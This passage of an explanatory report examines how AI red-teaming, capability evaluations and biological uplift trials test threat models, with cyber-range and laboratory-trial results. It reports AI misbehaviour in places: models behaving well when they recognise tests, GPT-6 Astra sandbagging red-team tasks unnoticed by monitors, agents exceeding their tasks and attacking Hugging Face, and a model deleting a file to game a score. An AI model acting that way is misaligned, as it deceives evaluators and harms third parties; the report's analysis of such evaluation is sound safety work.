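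Attacker skill made a large difference even within these tests. Of the 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini, 18 came from the 1,000 random attacks and 231 from the 500 expert-guided attacks, about 26 times as many per attack. A company that reported only the number of attempts would leave out the attackers' skill, which matters more.

The share of attempts that fail can also mislead. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that tests by the institute (AISI), a government body, involved 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. About 97% of attempts failed, if each behaviour came from a separate attempt, but the testers still got past the safeguards of every model.

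According to Business Standard, Anthropic argues in a November 2026 paper that a model may refuse a request at first but comply after several follow-up questions. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss this. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

Evaluators may have to change the rules of a test for safety reasons. AISI used to give AI agents internet access in some cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

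These precautions were necessary, but real attackers will not adopt them. An agent that fails a task under the new controls might have succeeded with the old access. AISI published the change, so readers can at least avoid treating earlier and later results as equivalent.

Outside testers depend on companies and governments for access. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. A month earlier, AISI had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If AISI has published no successful attack on a model, readers need to check whether it was able to test that model.

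### When the model recognises the test

A red team's failure means less if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of exposing an agent's tendency to steal code, if the agent has one and does not know it is under test. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the agent recognises the exercise and behaves itself throughout. The team's real chance is then 30%, and its failure lowers the probability from 0.5 to:

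(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

If the agent always recognises the exercise, the assessor cannot learn from the failure how the agent behaves at other times. Nuclear plants that strengthen their security before an announced exercise create the same problem.

Repeating a red-team test will not help if the same clue shows the model every time that it is being tested. Testers can try to remove such clues, for example by building exercises from records of ordinary work. They can also look for signs inside the model that it recognises a test and suppress them, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour then increased, which suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

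A successful attack can also be weaker evidence if the model recognized the exercise, because an agent that thinks it is in a game might break rules it would follow in real use. This matters less when a red team obtains dangerous instructions from a model, because the instructions are just as useful to a criminal whatever the model believed about the situation.

For readers to judge a failed attack, a company should state in its system card who the testers were, how long they had, which version of the model they could use and what the rules forbade. It should also report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and how the company looked for those signs. Without this information, a sentence such as "our red team found no way past the safeguards" is compatible with almost any value of *d*.

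The same doubt arises when the red team is an AI model. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on tasks that included red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Assessors can check for this by planting weaknesses that the AI tester has the skill to find. If the tester overlooks them, assessors should give little weight to its failure to find other flaws.

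## Capability evaluations as tests of single steps

Capability evaluations are narrower than red-team exercises. Evaluators give an AI model a task that represents part of a scenario, often a single step. Suppose a threat model assumes that amateurs can't steal a company's data because, after breaking into one computer, they don't know how to reach the others. Evaluators can test whether an AI model could do that step for them. If it can, the assumption is wrong, but the amateurs still have to complete every other step.

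### From a scenario to a decision

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, follow one example from a threat model to a threshold. They work at the company now called Irregular and use the procedure described earlier, in which each choice narrows the next. An official must decide whether to allow the use of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The evaluators go through these stages:

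1. **Decision.** The official will decide about the coming year, in one state, and experts will interpret the results.
2. **Scenario.** A developer who works at an infrastructure site attacks it from the inside.
3. **Bottleneck.** This person can already program and knows the site. The difficult part is moving from one computer to the next while still being able to run malicious code.
4. **Proxy task.** The AI system writes code to spread through a test network and wipe a server, against the security products that infrastructure sites in that state have to use.
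5. **Threshold.** The system counts as dangerous if its code works 10% of the time.

The evaluators then run the test and compare the score with the threshold. Suppose the code works in 4 of 50 attempts. The 8% success rate is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%, so the true rate could easily be above it. Gekker and colleagues want experts to be able to agree on whether a result exceeds the threshold, which requires deciding beforehand how to treat a close result. The evaluators could require the upper end of the interval to be below 10%. Thirty attempts without a success would just about meet that standard, by the rule of three.

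They also say that a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and correspond strongly to the threat model. The second requirement is harder to meet. The 10% in the example is a working assumption, and the test does not show that attacks are more likely at 10% than at 5%. Evidence for that link has to come from elsewhere, such as the expert estimates described earlier.

### Three types of assessment

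The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the AI developers who belong to this industry group carry out such tests. It lists three common types, each of which can test a different part of a threat model:

| Type | What evaluators do | What it can test | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare a new model's scores with those of a model they have already assessed | Whether the new model is likely to add to the risk | The earlier model was safe enough, and the scores track dangerous skills |
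| Bottleneck | Test a skill that experts think attackers lack | Whether the model can supply that skill | Attackers really need the skill |
| Threat simulation | Have people or a model carry out a large part of a scenario | Whether the steps work together, and how much the model helps | The simulated conditions resemble real ones |

A relative assessment relies mostly on automated tests, so developers can finish one in days and use it to clear a model that is weaker than one already in use. But small increases can add up across successive models. If each of ten models scores 5% higher than the one before, the last scores 63% higher than the starting point. Developers can catch this cumulative increase by comparing each new model with the last one they assessed in full.

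A bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks. If experts have identified the wrong bottleneck, the model can fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way. The forum also points out that evaluators usually test one model at a time. An attacker could use one model to plan an attack and another to write the code, even if neither could do both.

Threat simulations come closest to testing the structure of the threat model, because evaluators don't have to assume which step is the bottleneck. If people using the AI model get through a step that experts thought would stop them, the threat model needs correcting. The laboratory trial of novices mentioned earlier is a test of this kind. But simulations are too expensive to repeat for every AI model, and the organisers often remove obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as finding a laboratory and materials.

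### Does "measurable" leave threats out?

Developers can't set thresholds for every conceivable risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives five criteria for choosing which capabilities the company formally tracks. The risk from a capability should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

A risk is plausible only if the threat model includes a believable path from the capability to the harm. Measuring the risk depends on the available tests, and a threat can be plausible for years before anyone knows how to test for it.

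OpenAI found that three areas met its criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It set two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development too.

OpenAI put five other areas that could involve severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria into "Research Categories". They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI does not say in its announcement which criterion each area failed. But it describes the tracked areas as having "mature evaluations" and says it is still developing threat models and tests for the others,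 so a lack of good tests is probably part of the reason.

OpenAI's requirement that a threat be "measurable" does not stop it from studying other threats, but it can keep them out of the part of the framework where a test result triggers safeguards. One argument for the requirement is that if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, staff will argue about it at the moment of release, when the pressure to go ahead is greatest. But being hard to measure doesn't make a threat less likely. Sandbagging is one such threat, and a model that holds back, as GPT-6 Astra did on some of OpenAI's tasks, can also make the cybersecurity and biology tests unreliable.

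A developer could instead apply safeguards by default when a threat is plausible and severe but nobody can test for it, then relax them once a test exists and the model fails it. This would be more burdensome, and developers would need some standard of plausibility to avoid guarding against everything.

The criteria may change, as the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time, and still referred readers to the framework's April 2025 version.

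### Google DeepMind's cost shares

Google DeepMind had better evidence than most developers for choosing which cyberattacks to test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Some researched published software flaws, while others wanted to add encryption to malware or make fraudulent emails more persuasive.

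These were requests for help, and many may have led nowhere, so they are closer to precursors than to 12,000 attacks. They can show what attackers want from AI, but people tend to ask for things they think a model can do, so requests to an early model may be a poor guide to how people would use a much better one.

Rodriguez and colleagues combined these records with data on ordinary cyberattacks and chose seven types to represent the threat:

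- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic
- intercepting communications
- SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about

They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

To find the bottlenecks, they studied 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, and divided each into seven phases. Ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and direct expenses each phase would require if a typical Google expert repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted days into money at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

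| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |

Each phase's share of an attack's cost is the most that AI could save an attacker in that phase. For an attack with the average shares, if AI made weaponization free, the total cost would fall by 36%, so the same budget would pay for 56% more attacks. If AI made installation free, the total cost would fall by only 3%.

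The estimates are fragile, however. Only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, though another expert reviewed each case. The average for the last phase is also dominated by one attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, in which hackers got into many organisations through a corrupted software update. Excluding that attack lowers the average cost of the phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

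A phase's share of the cost also shows only whether the phase is slow, not whether an attacker can do it at all. The figures describe a security expert at Google, who can do every phase but spends longer on some. An amateur who can't install malware can't complete the attack, even though installation takes an expert little time. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* makes the general point that the danger of a capability depends on what the actor already has. To apply the cost method to amateurs, researchers would need separate estimates, with some phases marked as impossible.

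Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The model is long out of date, so its score has little bearing on current risk.

The comparison of tests with attack phases has more lasting value. The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those in exploiting flaws. Developers had paid much more attention to exploitation, so they might have overlooked the area where AI was already more useful. Comparing tests with a list of phases can reveal such gaps, but only for phases on the list.

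The researchers meant to measure how much AI reduces the effort each phase takes, but they mainly report the percentage of challenges solved. A defender can't tell from a 40% success rate whether AI saves an attacker an hour or a month. To find out, researchers could time experts on the same work with and without the model.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, the model must steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones so evaluators can give credit for partial progress. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

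AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Tests of separate skills would have been a poor guide to this result. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. If each of the 32 steps had been that hard, and the model had only one try at each, its chance of finishing would have been:

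0.73³² ≈ 0.00004

It finished 30% of the time, presumably because many steps were easier and it could try again after a mistake. Multiplying scores from separate tests in a threat model can therefore make an attack look almost impossible when it isn't.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The improvement could be luck, since the earlier three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Either result refutes the assumption that an attack of this length needs a skilled person to connect the steps.

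But this network was easy to attack. It had no defenders watching it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and AISI had already given it access. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose runs took about 15 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

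Between them, the two simulations test some assumptions about attackers and leave others alone:

| Assumption | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled person must guide the attack | False for a weakly defended network | False for this better-defended network |
| The attacker needs a weakness that someone planted | Not tested | False |
| Getting access to the network is a serious obstacle | Not tested | Not properly tested |
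| Human defenders would notice and respond | Not tested | Not tested |

In Zero Energy, the models started with a connection to the network but no passwords. A misconfigured router let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The security software responded automatically, but no people were on watch. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result applies to someone who has bypassed or removed those safeguards.

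The last row of the table matters a great deal to real attackers. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and can try five times, it has an 83% chance of at least one success. If defenders throw it out after the first failure and close the hole, its chance stays at 30%. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the simulation, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one.

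### Assumptions to declare and justify

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers who use evaluations to show that a model is safe should publish the assumptions behind them and let outside experts review the justification. For an existing model, they list three:

1. The threat model covers every relevant way the model could cause harm.
2. The proxy tasks are valid, so a model that fails them can't do the dangerous task either.
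3. The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Like red teams, capability evaluations give more reason for optimism about misuse by people than about an AI system that acts on its own, because such a system may find a route no human would think of, or hide what it can do.

Developers also use evaluations to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for warning signs, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach. Three of them apply the assumptions above to future threats and to the warning signs. The other four are new:

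- A model can't become dangerous without showing the warning signs first.
- Developers will have to add enough computing power between the warning signs and the danger to notice in time.
- Developers keep track of everything that improves a model, including better data and training methods.
- Their forecasts are accurate.

The Zero Energy results are a reason to doubt the second of these. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Someone who looked only at whether the attack succeeded would have had no warning of this jump. Partial scores, like the milestones in The Last Ones, might have given one.

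Barnett and Thiergart would let development of a high-risk system continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability. Applied literally to the first assumption, this standard would block every such system, because no test can show that a list of threats is complete. A regulator could more reasonably ask developers how they searched for missing threats and what they would do if they had overlooked one. The demand to publish the assumptions is useful under any standard, because reviewers can't challenge an assumption they haven't seen.

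### What a pass or a fail proves

The second assumption depends on the fact that a proxy task testing a necessary step can rule out a threat but can't establish one. Suppose nobody can break into a certain company without writing malware that its security software misses. A model that can't write such malware can't carry out the break-in alone, but a model that can write it may still fail at another step.

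Even a pass may not show that a model has the skill being tested. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. In another case, a model answered a hacking challenge without opening the file that contained the answer, because the challenge was in its training data. Evaluators would not have noticed either problem from the score alone, so they need to read the record of what the model did and use tests that have never been public.

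Even a genuine pass does not show that a model would cause harm. A model might write working malware that ordinary security software deletes at once. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm it does. Similarly, a model that solves twice as many hacking challenges may not double the number of successful attacks, which also depends on the attackers and the other barriers they face.

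Failing a test rules out a threat only if the dangerous task requires the tested skill and the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. In the Google DeepMind study, Gemini 2.0 Flash could enter only 30 commands per challenge. An attacker has no such limit, so some of Gemini's 39 failures may reflect the limit rather than the model's ability. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens, and its results were still improving at that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

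Evaluators can check how thorough they have been by increasing the effort until the score stops rising. The Frontier Model Forum recommends several other precautions:

- Use a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that a refusal doesn't look like inability.
- Give the model the tools and prompting methods that the expected attacker would have.
- Leave a margin below the threshold, or set a date for repeating the test, because people find better ways to use a model after its release.

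Evaluators can also misread where a model failed. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers that came first. AISI warned against concluding that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment, and a later version completed the simulation.

### Why the tests miss unlisted scenarios

In Gekker and colleagues' example, the official was concerned only with insiders. An employee already knows the site, so the evaluators did not test whether the AI system could research a target from the outside. The system could therefore be judged safe even if it were excellent at such research.

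Most tests share this limit. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, a broader group than capability evaluations, and classed 170 as testing known risks, mostly with preset prompts. Only two looked for unforeseen risks. One used language models to write large numbers of new tests, and the other let several models interact to see what would happen. Both found unexpected behaviour, so such searches are possible, but two studies are too few to show how much these searches would miss.

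Simulations like Zero Energy are a partial exception. AISI set the goal but left the route open, and the models found ways in that AISI had not planned. This kind of evaluation can therefore reveal a missing route to a harm already in the threat model, but not a missing harm, because the evaluators score only progress towards the goal they chose.

A model may still do something during a test that belongs in the threat model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test, and their score would not have revealed that they might attack another company to get the answers. Evaluators should therefore read the records of both failed and successful runs, and report anything unexpected to the people who maintain the list of scenarios.

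## Testing the threat model of AI-assisted biological attack

AI companies have to decide whether a new model makes a biological attack more likely, even though no known attack provides data on what an AI model would contribute. Their threat models often involve a novice with little laboratory training who wants to make a known biological agent and asks an AI model for help. Researchers have tested parts of this threat model using volunteers, harmless laboratory tasks and hypothetical plans.

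### What stops would-be attackers?

The threat model assumes that most would-be attackers fail because they lack knowledge. If so, an AI model that explains what to do removes the main barrier.

Many laboratory scientists think hands-on skill is the harder part. They call it tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily write down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under an experienced teacher. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that people have to adapt written instructions to their own equipment, materials and expertise, and gives this as a reason to doubt that step-by-step advice from an AI model removes the barrier.

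Others think the tacit knowledge barrier is weaker than it looks. An 80,000 Hours interview with Richard Moulange has a section titled "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites Brent and McKelvey as reporting in 2025 that AI models could already guide users through a difficult piece of virus work.

The main barrier could also be materials, since a novice needs a laboratory and supplies, or intent, if hardly anyone able to cause an epidemic wants to. It may differ between attackers, because a trained virologist already has the skill that a novice lacks. An article from the University of Cambridge says AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work and the attacker's existing abilities, and calls the move into the physical world "a significant pinch point".

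These views imply different results for uplift, the increase in a person's success at a task when they can use an AI model as well as the other tools available. If knowledge is the barrier, AI should help novices write better plans and succeed more often in the laboratory. If skill is the barrier, AI may improve their plans but should make little difference to their laboratory work. Trials in a stocked laboratory can't test the other two views, because the organisers supply the materials and pay people to try.

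### Plans on paper and answers on a screen

The early tests covered only planning. In a 2024 RAND exercise, one group planned a biological attack with the help of a language model, while a comparison group used only the internet. Anterola and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI test in which GPT-4 made the 100 participants at most slightly more accurate, and the difference could have been due to chance.

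These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. Even at the time, they had two possible explanations. The models may have known too little to help, or the internet may already have supplied what people needed. RAND scored each plan as a whole, so its result doesn't show which stage of the plans was weakest.

More recent models help novices a lot with biology problems that can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

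This is good evidence that AI can supply knowledge, but the novices didn't get everything the models could provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. The novices may have scored lower than the models partly because they had older models, but Zhang also found that models often did better alone than with a novice directing them.

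### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest test of whether such knowledge is useful in the laboratory is the randomised trial that forecasters had tried to predict, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory tasks. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

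The five tasks used harmless materials to represent steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

An assessor can work out how far this result should change a belief. Nine people finished, and the two groups were almost the same size. If AI made no difference, the chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group is about 25%. If AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing, each finisher would have a two-thirds chance of coming from that group, and the chance of exactly four falls to about 10%. An assessor who began with equal confidence in the two possibilities would give the doubling a probability of

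0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) ≈ 0.29

That is about as informative as the red team failing at one attack that had a 60% chance of success. The trial had less statistical power than planned because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

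Other measures were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

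Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a result like this should not count as evidence of safety just because it isn't statistically significant. They say researchers should decide in advance how much uplift would matter, then check whether the data exclude it. If the threshold is fivefold uplift, as in their example, the trial is reassuring because both intervals end well below five, but it is not reassuring if twofold uplift would matter. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, but others might choose a lower threshold.

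Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters. To have that chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

At first sight, the trial supports the view that hands-on skill is the barrier. One of the available models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author's reflections on the trial (METR, 2026). Yet novices who could consult it finished no more often than those who could not.

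But this explanation assumes that the models gave the novices good advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the records of one of the core tasks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for it, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. However, many had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

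The success rate was therefore 20% among everyone who requested materials, but 41% among those with a workable plan. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same rate as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the lab.

These figures support both views to some extent. About half of the 60 never had a workable plan, so knowledge was a barrier even with AI. But 17 of the 29 who had one still failed, as the skill view predicts. The trial also gives some support to the idea that people learn practical work by watching it, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

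A smaller experiment gave a more positive result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

| | With AI | Internet only |
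|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Succeeded within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Even if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this much better on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which would have narrowed the gap if the internet group needed more help. The task was too easy to be a good test, since most of the internet group eventually completed it.

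The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice goes wrong. In preliminary runs, another version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. That fits the argument that general instructions have to be adapted to the setting where someone uses them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should concentrate on recording where people succeed and fail, because statistical significance is too hard to achieve. Vaccaro and colleagues instead want larger trials with strict statistical standards. The SecureBio and RAND analysis is a good argument for detailed records, as it showed more about why novices failed than the completion rates could. But records from ten people can't establish a useful upper limit on the uplift, and a company needs that limit before it can call a model safe.

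### Trials with newer models

In 2026, developers mostly went back to testing plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with Kimi K3, a model that anyone could already download. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, had five hours to write a plan for recreating a known pandemic virus. An expert scored each plan against 14 criteria.

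The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, and the other nine averaged about one point.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. Its comparison of the two models can help assess whether releasing Beam adds to the risk from models already available, but not how much either model helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

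The outlier also deserves more attention than the median, because a threat model of rare attacks concerns the few people who might succeed. One of the ten participants got much further than the rest. With a group this small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such people runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Reflection could have examined what that participant did differently and whether others could copy it.

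Some of the zeros may also reflect refusals rather than ignorance. Beam refused about 65% of high-risk requests in a separate test. It scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the typical expert. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

Anthropic has run trials relevant to people with more expertise. It divides the scores of participants who used AI by the scores of those who didn't. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, slightly less helpful than its predecessor and more prone to critical errors. In April, its assessors judged that none of the plans produced with Mythos Preview was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

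The samples were small and the ratios came without confidence intervals, so the apparent rise and fall may be noise. A model could also have performed below its ability if it detected that it was being tested. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the trials to check either explanation.

Trials with experts are still important because they test a different threat model. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the novices in the laboratory trial often could not. If AI mainly helps people who already have hands-on skills, a trial of novices could find almost no effect while the risk from experts grew.

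### The stage that limits the whole chain

Anterola and colleagues argue that even if AI is very good at planning, it may make little difference to the actual risk of a biological attack. They divide an attack into stages, from planning through materials and laboratory work to release and avoiding detection. They multiply the chances of success at each stage, as SaferAI's cyber models do, so the total can't be higher than the chance at the hardest stage, or bottleneck. They place the current bottlenecks at the stages that depend on physical work and hands-on skill.

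Some invented figures for a four-stage attack show what this argument can and can't establish:

| | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Release | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 1 in 25,000 |
| AI makes planning certain to succeed | 100% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| AI also helps with laboratory work | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| There are also three ways to get materials | 100% | 27% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 370 |

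In the second row, the attack's chance of success is still very low and can't exceed 2%, whatever happens at the other stages. But it is five times as high as before, although the bottleneck hasn't changed. So AI may have raised the risk even when the argument correctly shows that the risk is still low.

By improving one stage, AI can multiply the total risk by at most one divided by that stage's chance of success without AI. If planning already succeeds 90% of the time with the internet, perfect planning raises the total risk by only 11%. If laboratory work succeeds 2% of the time, AI could in principle multiply the total risk by 50. Anterola and colleagues are therefore right to want the closest monitoring at the bottleneck. But they also describe AI's help with planning as large and close to its maximum, which implies that later models can add little at that stage and that earlier ones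 may already have raised the risk.

They raise two objections to their own argument. One is that attackers may have several ways to complete a stage. In the last row of the table, each of three independent ways to get materials works 10% of the time, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A threat model that includes only one of them understates the risk.

The other objection is that the barriers are weakening. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may turn some physical problems into information problems, which AI can help with. The authors therefore call their reassurance a "time-limited assumption". Righetti, Lukosiute and Black make a related point about AI agents that write software in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Biosecurity specialists used to think of chatbots as helping novices and specialised biological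 models as helping experts, but an agent might modify or build a specialised model for someone who couldn't do so alone.

The evidence so far suggests that laboratory work is still a bottleneck for AI. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two met about 41% of the criteria. The agents did better with a one-sentence hint, which suggests they often had the knowledge but didn't see that it applied. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. The test is small, comes from a company that works on such agents, and covers ordinary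 drug and genetics research.

The product also leaves out the number of people who attempt an attack. AI could raise that number by making an attack look feasible, even if no stage became easier. None of the measures that Anterola and colleagues reviewed tests the release stage. Nobody can safely run a realistic trial of that stage, so its place in the threat model depends on expert judgement.

### What would settle the dispute

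The laboratory trial found no significant uplift from the models of mid-2025, but that result can't be assumed to hold for later models. According to the SecureBio and RAND analysis, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and they handle badly worded questions better. People are also getting more practice at using AI. A positive result would have been more likely to hold, since a later model is likely to be at least as helpful unless its developer adds safeguards.

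No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, though Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some for more capable models. Because trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its test scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. This would be useful with enough trials, but so far there is only one large laboratory trial. In that trial, high test scores went with little or no uplift, and a single result can't show how uplift changes as scores rise.

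New trials would be more informative if researchers agreed beforehand what each view predicts:

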